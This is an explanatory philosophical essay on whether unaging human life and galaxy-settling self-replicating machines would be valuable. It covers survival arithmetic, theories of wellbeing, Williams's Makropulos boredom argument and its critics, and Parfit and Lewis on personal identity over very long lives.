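# The Value of Indefinitely Extended Human Life and of Self-Replicating Expansion into Space

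## What does it mean to ask whether a far future would be valuable?

Ethicists who study the value of the far future compare ways life might go on over thousands or millions of years, and ask which would be good, for whom, and by what standard. Many of their ideas come from older debates about what makes a life go well and from population ethics, the study of how to rank populations of different sizes.

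Two imagined futures make the question more specific. In case A, people in a society like today's stop ageing and nothing else changes. They keep the bodies of healthy adults and go on working, marrying, arguing and paying rent. In case B, machines spread out from Earth, building copies of themselves from whatever material they find, until they have settled the galaxy. This need not make anyone's life longer or better, and the machines may or may not be able to feel, think or want anything.

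### How long is a life without ageing?

Case A is about unaging life, which can still end by accident, violence or choice, rather than unending life, which could not end at all. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, a survey of the philosophical debate, make the same distinction in different terms. A "medically immortal" person cannot die of natural causes but can still die in a bad stunt, while a "truly immortal" person cannot die of any cause. They find it hard to see how a purely physical being could be truly immortal. Objections to living forever, such as Bernard Williams's argument that an eternal life would become unbearable, may or may not therefore apply to case A, where everyone eventually dies.

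If the risk of dying in any given year is a constant *r* above zero, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls toward zero as *n* grows. Adding up those chances for every future year gives the average number of full years still to come, (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is almost exactly 1/*r* when *r* is small. A yearly risk of 0.05 per cent therefore gives an average of about 2,000 more years. That risk is realistic for people who die only by mishap. Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?* puts an American adult's yearly chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 1,743, or 0.057 per cent.

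The average overstates how long most people would live, because a few very long lives pull it up. At an annual risk of death of 0.05 per cent, half the population would be dead within about 1,390 years. Some 37 per cent would outlive the average, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000 years. The chance of living for ever is zero, because the chance of surviving *n* years, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, approaches zero as *n* grows. "Indefinite" here therefore means without a fixed limit, not infinite.

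The same sum works for other risks. Econlib (2009), an economics website, ran it for American children aged 5 to 14 at their 2005 death rate, and got an average of 6,135 years. That rate has since fallen to 14 deaths per 100,000, according to the 2025 figures that Advisory Board (2026) reported; for Americans of 85 and over the rate was 12,787.5. There is even an animal to try the formula on. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research kept about 1,800 *Hydra*, tiny freshwater polyps, in glass dishes for almost ten years. As the institute's *Forever young* (2015) describes, the polyps' yearly risk of death stayed flat at 0.6 per cent, which would leave 5 per cent of them alive after 500 years. The formula gives the same answer. (Most of the polyps that did die had accidents. Some stuck to the lid of the dish and dried out, and the staff dropped others on the floor.)

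| Yearly risk, if it never changed | Average remaining life | Half would be dead within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014% (US children aged 5–14, 2025) | about 7,100 years | about 5,000 years |
| 0.05% (assumed for case A) | about 2,000 years | about 1,390 years |
| 0.6% (*Hydra*) | about 167 years | about 115 years |
| 12.8% (Americans aged 85 and over, 2025) | about 8 years | about 5 years |

The weak point is the assumption that *r* is constant. One year's accident statistics from a country at peace are a poor guide to the next two millennia. If a war or plague killed 5 per cent of the population once a century, that alone would add about 0.05 per cent to the average yearly risk and cut the average life to roughly 1,000 years. Risk also varies between people. If half of them faced a yearly risk of 0.025 per cent and half a risk of 0.075 per cent, the average life would be about 2,670 years, even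 though the average risk was still 0.05 per cent. So 2,000 years is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, though that is good enough for ethics.

Even the pessimistic versions lie far outside human experience. Atwal's *Oldest person ever*, for Guinness World Records, lists the longest verified human life as that of Jeanne Calment of Arles, who lived 122 years and 164 days (21 February 1875 to 4 August 1997). The oldest person now alive is Ethel Caterham of Britain, who is 117 and led the November ranking in Diario de Pernambuco's *Pernambucana está entre as cinco pessoas mais velhas do mundo* (2026). She could not pass Calment before February 2032. Nobody has lived even a tenth of the average life in case A, so claims about what such a life would be like are extrapolations.

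### Good for someone, and simply good

When people call a long life good, they usually mean good for the person who lives it. Philosophers call this kind of value wellbeing. The entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Something has impersonal value if it makes the world better, whether or not it is better for anyone in particular.

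In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that the distinction between "good" and "good for" is confused. He thought that if someone calls pleasure "good for me", that can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that this person has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. The reply seems right, and the two cases help to show why. Someone could believe that case A is wonderful for each person in it and still doubt that it makes the world better, perhaps because the same people would occupy every place for centuries. Someone could also believe that a galaxy of intricate machines is finer than a galaxy of bare rock, while admitting that it is good for nobody. Welfarists, who hold that only wellbeing has value, would reject the second belief, because to them a galaxy of machines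 that feel and want nothing is worth exactly as much as an empty one, unless it benefits somebody elsewhere.

Independently of this distinction, value can be final or instrumental. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it leads to, as money is. The difference matters in Case B because a probe whose only function is to build more probes is a means to a means. However long the chain of probes grows, it has instrumental value only if something along the way has final value.

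Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing final value with intrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its own internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the claim that some things have final value that is not intrinsic. The last surviving copy of a poem might be an example. One could treasure it for its own sake, but partly because no other copy exists, which is a fact about the rest of the world. If that is possible, making copies of a thing can lower the value of the original without changing its internal properties, which matters when judging a future that consists of copying.

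### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life good for someone into three groups.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. They would judge case A by how the added centuries feel to the people living them, and case B by whether the machines feel anything. Preference theorists hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants. They would ask whether people in case A keep having wants they can satisfy, and whether the machines in case B have wants at all or only instructions. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they give or the wishes they fulfil. They would ask whether longer lives contain more of those goods, and whether anything in the settled galaxy can have knowledge or friendships.

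In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe that these three accounts have fairly similar practical implications today, since money, health and education are useful on all of them. They expect the accounts to diverge in a civilisation that can design new kinds of beings. Such a civilisation could fill space with "happiness machines" that live in permanent bliss, without autonomy or growth. A hedonist might consider this close to the best possible outcome, while an objective-list theorist might think that nearly everything of value had been lost.

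Each account also has its own problems when lives are very long or very numerous. In the standard test for hedonism, a soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of rich human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasure adds up over time, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people say they would still choose the human life, though some accept the oyster's. John Stuart Mill's answer was that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, so no quantity of the lower kind can match them. Critics reply that if something besides pleasantness makes those pleasures better, Mill is no longer a hedonist. Anyone who chooses the human life accepts that extra time cannot make up for a life with so little in it, so the value of the extra centuries in case A depends on what they contain.

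A test case for the preference view comes from John Rawls, who imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about the alternatives, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for this mathematician. They will find it hard to argue that life goes badly for a machine that wants only to copy itself and always succeeds, provided that it truly wants anything.

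Objective-list theorists can dismiss both the oyster and the grass-counter, but they have to tell people that something can be good for them even if they neither enjoy it nor want it. Some soften this by holding that a good on the list benefits a person only if it also brings pleasure or satisfies a desire.

### Who counts

None of this applies to something without interests, so the value of case B depends heavily on whether the machines have interests. We need to distinguish three terms.

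A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal whose suffering there is some reason to avoid on the animal's own account, whatever the consequences for others. A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Personhood takes more: a person is a subject with self-awareness, and with a character and concerns that hang together over time. (Some philosophers use "moral person" for any being with the highest moral status. The narrower psychological sense is the one meant here.)

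A newborn baby is conscious, and most people give it the same moral status as an adult, but it is not yet a person in this sense because it has no idea of itself as someone with a past and a future. Philosophers have found this combination very hard to explain. If adults have their status because they are self-aware, babies seem to fall short of it, but if consciousness alone is enough, many animals have the same status too. People also disagree about the moral status of humans who have permanently lost the capacity for consciousness, and some environmentalists extend moral status to whole ecosystems, which are neither conscious nor persons.

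The people in case A begin with all three properties. A machine in case B might have none of them, or some without the others. One could imagine a probe with faint experiences and no sense of self, or one that keeps a detailed model of itself and pursues steady aims for a million years while feeling nothing, though philosophers would dispute whether to call the second a person. The machines' ability to copy themselves doesn't show which of the properties they have, since bacteria can copy themselves too.

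### Adding lives together

Indefinite life extension and expansion into space both change how many beings live and how well they live, so judging them requires a rule for comparing whole populations. On the total view, the better population is the one with the greater sum of wellbeing, while on the average view it is the one with more wellbeing per life.

Suppose Earth has room for one more person at any time over the next 2,000 years. That room could go to one unaging person or to 25 people in succession, each living for 80 years. If every year of life is worth one unit of wellbeing, both options yield 2,000 units, so the total view ranks them equally. The average view favours the single long life, which contains 2,000 units per person rather than 80. But the later centuries of a long life may well be worth less than the early ones. If the long life were worth only 1,500 units, the total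 view would favour the 25 short lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this possibility when comparing populations of long-lived and short-lived beings.

They also describe a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. If the threshold is 100 units, the 25 short lives together count as −500, even though all 25 people are happy. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether replacing ordinary generations with unaging people counts as a gain or a loss, even before anyone knows what an unaging life is like.

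In case B, the rules can conflict on a far larger scale. If the machines have no wellbeing, the total and the average don't change. If the galaxy instead fills with conscious beings whose lives are worth living but slightly worse than those on Earth, the total rises enormously and the average falls.

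## Would a life without end become unbearable to the one who lives it?

Any comparison between long lives and short ones depends on what the later centuries of a very long life would be worth to the person living them. The best-known argument that they would have no value, or negative value, is in *The Makropulos case* (1973) by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He wrote it for a lecture series on the immortality of the soul or a "kindred spiritual subject", but said his own subject was the soul's mortality, which he considered a good thing.

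### The woman who stopped ageing

Elina Makropulos is the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Her father, court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried an elixir of life on her, and she stopped ageing. She is now 342 and, in Williams's telling, has been 42 for three hundred years. She has gone by a string of names with the initials E.M. and is a celebrated singer, but none of it matters to her any more. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." The elixir works for three hundred years at a time. She refuses to drink it again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

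Williams got Elina Makropulos's ages slightly wrong. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, follow the philosopher Connie Rosati and say she is 337, with the body of a 37-year-old. They add that Williams was 42 when he gave the lecture.

The kind of long life Elina had matters more. She did not age, but she could still have died in an accident or been murdered. Her life was therefore unaging, like the lives in case A, rather than unending. Everyone she knew also grew old while she did not, which would not happen in case A, so loneliness may have caused her trouble as much as the length of her life did.

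Williams thought she had lived so long that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her, and that the same would eventually be true of anyone.

### Why death is bad and immortality worse

Williams thought that death can be a harm, against the Epicureans, who argued that it is harmless because the dead no longer exist to be troubled by it. He replied that anyone who wants something has a reason to resist whatever would prevent it, and death prevents people from getting much of what they want.

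Not every desire gives a person a reason to go on living. Someone in hospital may want painkillers for as long as she lives and also want to die soon. Williams calls her desire for painkillers conditional, because she has it only on the assumption that she will be alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see one's children grow up, finish a novel or win a political fight, gives a person a reason to be alive in the first place. Williams's test case is a man who considers suicide and decides to go on living. The desire that settled the question for him cannot have been one that assumed he would be alive. Most people have many categorical desires, so losing one project rarely leaves them without a reason to live. Williams doubted that the bare wish to stay alive could be enough by itself, because a person who seriously asks whether to go on living needs something to live for.

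Death is therefore a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires, whether at 40 or at 400, but not for someone who has permanently lost them all. Since a person can die too late as well as too early, Williams could consistently say that people are right to resist death today and that they are also fortunate to be unable to resist it for ever.

His case against immortality then goes roughly like this:

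1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Her character limits which categorical desires she can come to have, so while it stays the same the supply is finite.
3. Each of those desires runs out in a finite time, because she either satisfies it or loses interest.
4. Given endless time, she will therefore run out of them all and fall into a boredom that nothing can relieve.
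5. She could escape by changing so much that she acquires quite different desires, but she has no reason now to want that later life, which might not even be hers.
6. So nobody has reason to want a life without end.

This version combines Gorman's reconstruction, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, with Pereira and Timmerman's. The fifth step raises a separate problem about identity over time, but the argument may fail at an earlier step.

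Williams answered the objection that boredom is only a feeling, which doctors can treat. He described Elina's kind of boredom as "almost perceptual in character", because through it she notices how little is left in her relationship with the world. A drug that removed only her boredom would stop her from noticing this without changing it. She would feel better, but she would lose a sensitivity worth having and have no more to live for than before.

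Gorman defends a version of this idea. Boredom cannot simply be the absence of desire, because a woman who sleeps forever and has no desires is not bored. Gorman takes the boredom in question to be an emotional response to the absence of desire, and separates it from more familiar kinds. Someone can be bored with coin collecting and still want to do other things, or be bored with everything for an afternoon and fine the next day. Williams needs boredom that covers everything and is correct because nothing remains that could hold the person's interest.

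Elina's boredom counts against long life only if she was right about her prospects, which is a demanding condition. Her certainty does not show that she was right. Someone who is bored with everything on Sunday and happily busy on Monday misperceived her situation on Sunday, and she would have lost nothing by taking a pill that cured her boredom.

### Do the desires run out?

Some philosophers deny that all reasons for living come from what a person wants. In an argument reported by Pereira and Timmerman, Thaddeus Metz imagines Mother Teresa bored throughout her work with the sick and poor. Metz thinks her life would still have been worth a good deal because she helped so many people. This is an imperfect counterexample, because if she wanted the poor to get help, she had a categorical desire and was bored only in the everyday sense. Still, the good she could do seems to be a reason for her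 to go on living even if she had stopped caring about it. Objective-list theorists of wellbeing can make a similar point about knowledge or friendship. But a person who has excellent reasons to live and doesn't care about any of them might still find life unbearable, so rejecting the first premise doesn't remove the worry.

The third premise has attracted more criticism. John Martin Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A climber may want to reach the top of Everest only once, whereas people go back to music, food, sex and prayer throughout their lives. The philosopher Corliss Lamont remarked that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. People tire of repeatable pleasures that come too close together, such as a favourite song played on a loop, but enjoy them again if they space them out.

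Shelly Kagan replies that novelty itself wears out. He suggests that after seeing millions of great paintings, a person would still have others left to see, but none new enough to engage them afresh. A defender of this view might say that every desire has a threshold, after which satisfying it again is worth nothing. Pereira and Timmerman object that no obvious principle fixes the threshold, and that the idea fits some goods badly. It would be odd to say that someone had had enough friends to get everything friendship has to offer.

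Gorman partly agrees with Kagan. Gorman argues that people get bored with a thing when they run out of features in it that they can care about, which is why a film can become boring by the hundredth viewing without getting any worse. Pleasure alone doesn't prevent this, because boredom is a lack of interest and a person can lose interest in something pleasant.

Philosophers disagree about whether repeatable pleasures can give someone a reason to keep living. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin describe a person who stays healthy and comfortable forever, with good meals and music every week and great sex once a month. They admit that this life lacks most of what people value, and claim only that the person has some reason to prefer it to death. Williams could answer that her desire for next week's dinner is merely conditional, since she wants the dinner only if she is alive to eat it. But his distinction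 allows that she may also want to be alive for the dinner. Her life does resemble that of the long-lived oyster, which many people would turn down for eighty human years. But that preference between two lives doesn't settle whether someone in Elina's position, who must choose between more life and death, has a reason to go on living.

Some desires may be inexhaustible without depending on repetition. Gorman offers two examples, the desire to paint one's best picture yet and the desire to do one good deed a day. A painter who succeeds can immediately want to do it again, but hers is the weaker example. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, she will beat her record forever, but all her later improvements together will add no more than the first one did. At some point she may stop noticing the difference. Good deeds look safer, because other people's needs keep changing and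 provide new occasions for them.

The second premise, that a fixed character allows only a finite supply, is harder to judge. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that Williams and his allies treat the world's supply of interests as fixed, like a large library whose books one could eventually finish. By the time someone had read every interesting novel on today's list, people would have written many more, and doctors who cured every present disease would meet new ones. Gorman answers that the supply of things that can interest a particular person may be finite even if the world's supply is not. She can't become interested in something merely because she needs an interest, since whatever she takes up has to connect with who she already is. A traveller who wants to get to London takes an interest in finding her seat on the plane, but that kind of interest doesn't sustain a life.

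This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the supply is finite. A walker may find only three roads at every junction and still never come to the end of them. To show that she must eventually stop, Williams would have to show that every route leads to a dead end, and he offers little support for that beyond a general claim about human character and the fictional case of Elina. Rosati's view that whether an endless life becomes unbearable depends on the person seems more likely. Some people find nearly everything interesting, and others are content with very little, like Rawls's grass-counter, who would be safe from boredom as long as there was grass to count.

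Forgetting might also prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* depends on remembering the other nineteen. But Roy Perrett finds a life of endless forgotten repetition "nauseating", and Gorman adds that an intelligent immortal would work out that she had probably done everything before. Both worries are strongest for infinite lives. A woman who takes up the piano again after a thousand years, knowing that she once played it, doesn't seem to be in a terrible position.

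Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the loss of categorical desires content-boredom. They separate it from motivation-boredom, in which someone still has projects but cannot get round to them because there is always time. Unaging people would not always have time, since any of them could die next week. Even a person who could never die would have to see the pyramids before they crumbled, and be at home in the right year to see a child's first steps. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also consider someone who could die but happens never to, and who somehow knows it. She might put everything off, they concede, though she might equally feel so lucky that she made a point of using her time well. (Whether love and achievement need a deadline to have value at all is another matter.)

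### Losing what one values

Most of these replies accept Williams's focus on desire. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, argues that this focus is mistaken, starting from a difficulty in Elina's story. If Elina had lost all her categorical desires, it is unclear how the bored woman could still be Elina, since Williams thought that such desires help to make someone the same person over time. If she still had them but they no longer moved her, then a person can be estranged even from her categorical desires, and something else has to explain which of them are truly hers. Mitchell-Yellin proposes that what she values explains this.

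To value something, on this view, is to be disposed to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see reasons for doing so, and to want to protect or promote it. Mitchell-Yellin gives the example of someone wearing a watch, who can sensibly go on valuing it but not go on wanting to get it. Getting what one wants ends the desire, and often one then begins to value the thing. A woman who married at eighteen and is holding her husband's hand in a hospice some sixty years later still values him.

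If that is right, satisfaction is much less of a danger than Williams thought, and loss is a greater one. People can want things that do not exist, and sometimes they invent them, but they cannot look after something that is gone. Over a very long life, people would see landscapes, careers, customs and other people disappear. However well their own minds lasted, the world might no longer contain what they cared about.

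The survival figures for case A show how often this might happen. If two people each face an independent 0.05 per cent risk of death per year and never part, they will have about 1,000 years together on average before one dies. The survivor will then live another 2,000 years on average. Grief might be a more serious problem than tedium in such a society, though people would suffer it far less often than Elina, who outlived each generation.

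Mitchell-Yellin does not claim that valuing must last for ever, and concedes that a long marriage is uncertain evidence about an endless one. Losing one valued thing also does not leave a life empty if the person comes to value others. Much depends on whether a person gains new values as fast as they lose old ones, and the same is true of desires.

### A model of renewal

Suppose a woman takes up *g* new projects a year on average, and each lasts an average of *T* years before she completes it, tires of it or loses it to events. If she begins with *N*₀ projects, the expected number after *t* years is

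*N*(*t*) = *gT* + (*N*₀ − *gT*)e^(−*t*/*T*).

As time passes, the second term approaches zero and the number settles at *gT*. With one new project every two years, each lasting ten years, she will have about five under way at any time. She then loses one and gains one every two years, and this can go on indefinitely. Each project is exhaustible, as the third premise requires. Endless time would exhaust a fixed stock of such projects, but she does not run out because new ones replace the old at the same rate.

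If projects begin and end at random, independently of one another, the woman will sometimes have none under way. With an average of five under way, this happens about once every 300 years and lasts two years on average. If she started one project a year instead of one every two years, she would have ten under way on average, and would be without any only about once every 22,000 years.

The model leaves out two possibilities that would support Williams's argument. The first empty spell might never end, because it might damage her ability to find new interests. Or she might find new projects less often as she got older, with the rate starting at, for example, one every two years and falling by 0.1 per cent a year.

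| Expected number | Constant renewal | Renewal falling by 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| New projects in the first 80 years | 40 | 38.4 |
| Under way at year 80 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under way at year 2,000 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Under way at year 8,000 | 5 | 0.002 |
| New projects in an endless life | no limit | 500 |

In the right-hand column, Williams is correct about unending life, and his worry also applies to case A. More than a third of the people in case A would live past the average of 2,000 years, and at that age each would have about a 50% chance of having no projects. In the left-hand column, he is wrong about both unending life and case A. The two columns differ by fewer than two projects over the first eighty years.

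### What people report about boredom and long life

On the whole, the oldest people don't report much boredom, although they should be the most bored if tedium built up steadily with experience. Among the older patients in *The association between boredom proneness, functional status, and views on ageing*, 82.5 per cent said they had no difficulty entertaining themselves, and 98.3 per cent did not feel "half dead and dull" without something exciting to do. But some 30 per cent often or always found their activities repetitive, while 36.7 per cent never did.

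We can learn little from these figures about healthy people of the same age. *Loneliness, boredom, and leisure in later life* links boredom among the old to illness, bereavement, changed living arrangements and lost access to transport. In case A, people would keep healthy adult bodies and so avoid several of these troubles. Data on boredom in old age may therefore exaggerate how bored unaging people would be. The research is also thin, and *Validation of the Japanese version of boredom proneness scale* notes that most discussion of boredom proneness has concerned younger people.

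Surveys about longer lives measure whether people think they would want one, not whether they would find it unbearable. The answers vary greatly with the question. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) draws on a survey of 8,750 US adults, who could name any age up to 200. The median answer in the full results (Pew Research Center, 2025) was 90, with 7 per cent choosing 120 or more and 16 per cent choosing an age below 80.

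In an earlier survey, from 2013, Pew Research Center asked about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. According to *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 56 per cent would refuse the treatments, although 68 per cent thought most other people would accept them. GMA Network reported that 2,012 people were surveyed and 38 per cent would accept. The median ideal lifespan was 90 then too.

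Other researchers asked roughly 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that let them live for ever at their current age. Futurism reported that about 33 per cent said yes, 42 per cent said no and 25 per cent were unsure. The youngest participants were psychology undergraduates, so the sample was not a cross-section of the country. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a National Geographic survey of 1,000 US adults in which 61 per cent said they would pause their biological age at a particular year, and 64 per cent said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline.

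The question about pausing is the closest to case A, and a clear majority said yes. People who name 90 as their ideal age are probably imagining an ordinary 90 and the frailty that follows. The word "forever" may put some people off because it suggests there is no way out. None of these surveys shows that people expect to be bored, and people could be wrong in either direction about whether they would be.

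Better surveys of the living would not settle the dispute, because nobody can measure a fall of 0.1 per cent a year in the supply of new interests over a single lifetime. The difference between forty projects and thirty-eight could be luck, or a matter of how one counts. Yet over 8,000 years, so slow a decline would turn a full life into an empty one. Optimists likewise cannot infer from eighty interesting years that the supply holds steady. The only sure way to find out would be to live far longer than anyone has. Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman thinks that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that no one has much reason to believe they are one of them.

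### The right to stop

Gorman sets out the choice as a gamble. Someone who drinks an elixir of true immortality gets infinitely bad value if she is prone to incurable boredom, and infinitely good value if she isn't. If she refuses, she gets an ordinary life worth 100 units either way. The expected value of drinking is undefined because the sum contains both plus and minus infinity. Gorman recommends great caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, since it might mean giving up infinite good, and that accepting must at least be permissible.

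The trouble comes from the infinite loss, which is possible only if the life cannot be ended. The New Statesman (2019) presents the puzzle using an elixir that cannot be reversed and rules out suicide. Elina, by contrast, could decline the next dose. Suppose an unaging woman has 1,000 good years, worth one unit each. She then becomes incurably bored, loses five units a year, and takes fifty years to be sure of it before she stops. Her life totals 750 units, against 80 for an ordinary life of eighty good years. Even if all of Williams's premises are true, she would still have had good reason to stop ageing.

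It does matter whether people must act to stop living or to go on. Elina would die by default and had to act to go on living. In case A people go on by default, so anyone who has had enough must act to die, perhaps against the law or the wishes of people who love them. A formal right to stop would do little for someone who could not bring herself to use it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a temporary loss of interest for a permanent one. Depression, which doctors can often treat, can convince someone that nothing will ever matter again. Fifty years of tedium would be a long time to endure for the sake of certainty, but a much shorter delay, with treatment, would avoid most of the errors. In the model with five projects on average and steady renewal, more than 99 per cent of the empty spells end within ten years.

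## Would the one who lives on still be the same person, or a person at all?

Williams's argument left a person one way to escape boredom, which was to change until she wanted quite different things. In *The Makropulos case*, he tried to rule this out by setting two conditions that an endless life must meet before she has reason to hope for it. The person living it must still be her (the identity condition), and the life must fit the aims that make her want to survive now (the attachment condition). He thought no endless life could meet both conditions and also avoid boredom.

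A future life can meet one condition, being one's own or fulfilling one's present aims, without meeting the other. A woman facing permanent solitary confinement will still be herself in her cell, but nothing she now lives for will be there. Her daughter's life may fulfil many of the woman's aims, even though her daughter is a different person.

### Serial lives, absorption and Teiresias

One way to live forever would be to have a series of separate lives, each with its own memories and character. A woman's body might never age, but wake every hundred years with a new mind. There may be no fact about whether the woman in the fourth life is the same person as the woman in the first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether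 this is the same club, Parfit thinks the question has no answer, and someone who knows all about the members and their meetings is not missing anything.

Applying the attachment condition to serial lives gives a clearer result. The first woman can't look forward to finishing her novel in the fourth life, because nobody there will remember starting it. She can wish the fourth woman well, much as she might a stranger.

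Other philosophers have imagined eternity as unbroken intellectual enquiry. Williams answered that someone totally and perpetually absorbed in an activity loses herself in it, and he meant this literally. A mathematician who loses herself in a proof for an afternoon later goes home and remembers the afternoon with pleasure. If she never stopped, her other concerns would lapse, and perhaps eventually her awareness of having any. But this objection applies only to absorption without breaks, and someone who did mathematics for nine centuries with regular breaks would not lose herself in this way.

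Williams's strangest example is Teiresias, the seer of Greek legend who lived as both a man and a woman and, in some versions, for seven generations. Williams called such a figure not a person but "a phenomenon". His thought seems to be that experience normally shapes character. If Teiresias lives every kind of life and each one reshapes him, no single character lasts through them all, and if none of them changes him, he merely undergoes experiences. This overlooks the ordinary case, in which people let some experiences change them and not others. A seer who stayed curious about human beings and grew a little wiser with each life would have a recognisable character.

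People in case A would be more likely to change slowly, as people do now but for much longer, than to live in any of these ways.

### How the links wear away

Parfit describes this kind of change in terms of psychological connections. A direct connection links an experience to a later memory of it, an intention to the act that carries it out, or an earlier stage of a lasting belief, desire or trait to a later one. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections and comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

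A person can be psychologically continuous with an earlier self without being strongly connected to it. A man of sixty is strongly connected to himself yesterday, as he was then to himself the day before, and so on back to his fortieth birthday. Yet he may remember almost nothing of that birthday. Strong connectedness is therefore not transitive, whereas identity is. If Bertie was the philosopher Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was its author. Parfit concludes that strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person over time. A psychological test of identity must rely on continuity instead, and require that it has the right kind of cause and does not branch.

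Suppose that half of a woman's direct links to her present self survive each period of 50 years. The share left after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/50).

After 1,000 years the share has halved twenty times, to about one in a million. If she began with 10,000 links, the expected number falls to one after about 660 years. Starting with a hundred times as many would postpone that by only about 330 years. But over any single day she keeps 99.996 per cent of her links, far more than strong connectedness requires, so an unbroken chain keeps her psychologically continuous with her present self throughout.

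Nobody has measured the 50-year figure, and it isn't clear how to count links. A more serious weakness is the assumption that all links fade at the same rate. The right-hand column below shows what happens if one link in twenty is durable and the number of durable links halves every 1,000 years.

| Time from now | Share left if all links halve every 50 years | Share left if one in twenty is durable |
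|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50% | 52% |
| 200 years | 6% | 10% |
| 500 years | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 2.5% |
| 2,000 years | about one in a trillion | 1.25% |

As with the renewal of projects, the two columns differ enormously in the long run and hardly at all in the first fifty years.

She might try to preserve her links by keeping a diary, but Parfit's example of a climber suggests a difficulty. The climber is knocked out in a fall, later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just beforehand, and years afterwards seems to remember the shout. On the strictest version of the psychological test, this isn't a memory, because it came from the companion's report and not in the normal way from the experience. Apparent memories from reading a diary would fail for the same reason. On looser versions, any reliable cause is enough, so a good diary might qualify.

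### Methuselah

The American philosopher David Lewis discussed a life of this kind in his essay "Survival and Identity". His Methuselah lives for 969 years, as in the Bible, but new memories crowd out old ones, and his opinions and ambitions fade with them. Lewis thought that being the same person required connectedness, so he needed a point at which too little was left, and for the sake of the example he set it at 137 years. Any 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then one complete person. Seven such stretches fit end to end, with ten years left over, but because a stretch can begin at any moment, his life contains infinitely many overlapping persons.

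If Lewis is right, nobody whose psychological links fade like Methuselah's can meet the identity condition for a thousand-year life. (If links halve every 50 years, about 15 per cent remain after 137 years.) Campbell (2001), in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, points out that on the standard psychological theory, by contrast, a future person can be you, and can have what matters in your survival, without any direct connection to you.

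Lewis said that short-lived creatures like us exaggerate when we say "in later life I will be a different person", but that for Methuselah the remark should be literally true. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replies that the remark has two meanings. It may mean only that Methuselah will have changed, as a white billiard ball is different once someone paints it red, or it may mean that he will have gone and "it will not be him any longer". Parfit thinks the second could be true only if Methuselah's continuity broke, which it never does.

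Parfit's description seems better because it doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off or infinitely many people in the same place at once. Lewis could reply that we may harmlessly count these people as one at any given time, but that is the count we started with. Parfit and Lewis could agree about every memory that Methuselah keeps or loses, but they differ over what to call the result.

Parfit also doubts that identity is what we should care about. Suppose that a woman divides into two people, each with her memories and character. Her relation to each is just what it would have been to her ordinary later self if the other had never existed. She can't be identical with both, since they are two people, but it would be odd to regard a double success as a death. Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity by saying that two people had shared her body and mind until the split. Parfit answers that,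 before the split, the first of these people already has the links that matter with the second's later life, even though the second is someone else. He allows that dividing might not be quite as good as ordinary survival, just as marrying twice may not be quite as good as marrying once but is still clearly different from staying single.

### Caring about oneself in a thousand years

If psychological links are what matter in survival, and links fade, a person may have less reason to care about her distant future. *On "The importance of self-identity"* (Parfit, 1971) suggests that indifference to oneself at another time may be defensible if the psychological links are weak. Parfit's later reply to Lewis distinguishes this indifference from impatience. An impatient person cares less about next year merely because it is further off. Someone else might care less about her distant future because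 so little of what she now hopes for, loves or believes will survive into it. Parfit argues that this second attitude can't be irrational, although it may lead her to act against her long-term self-interest.

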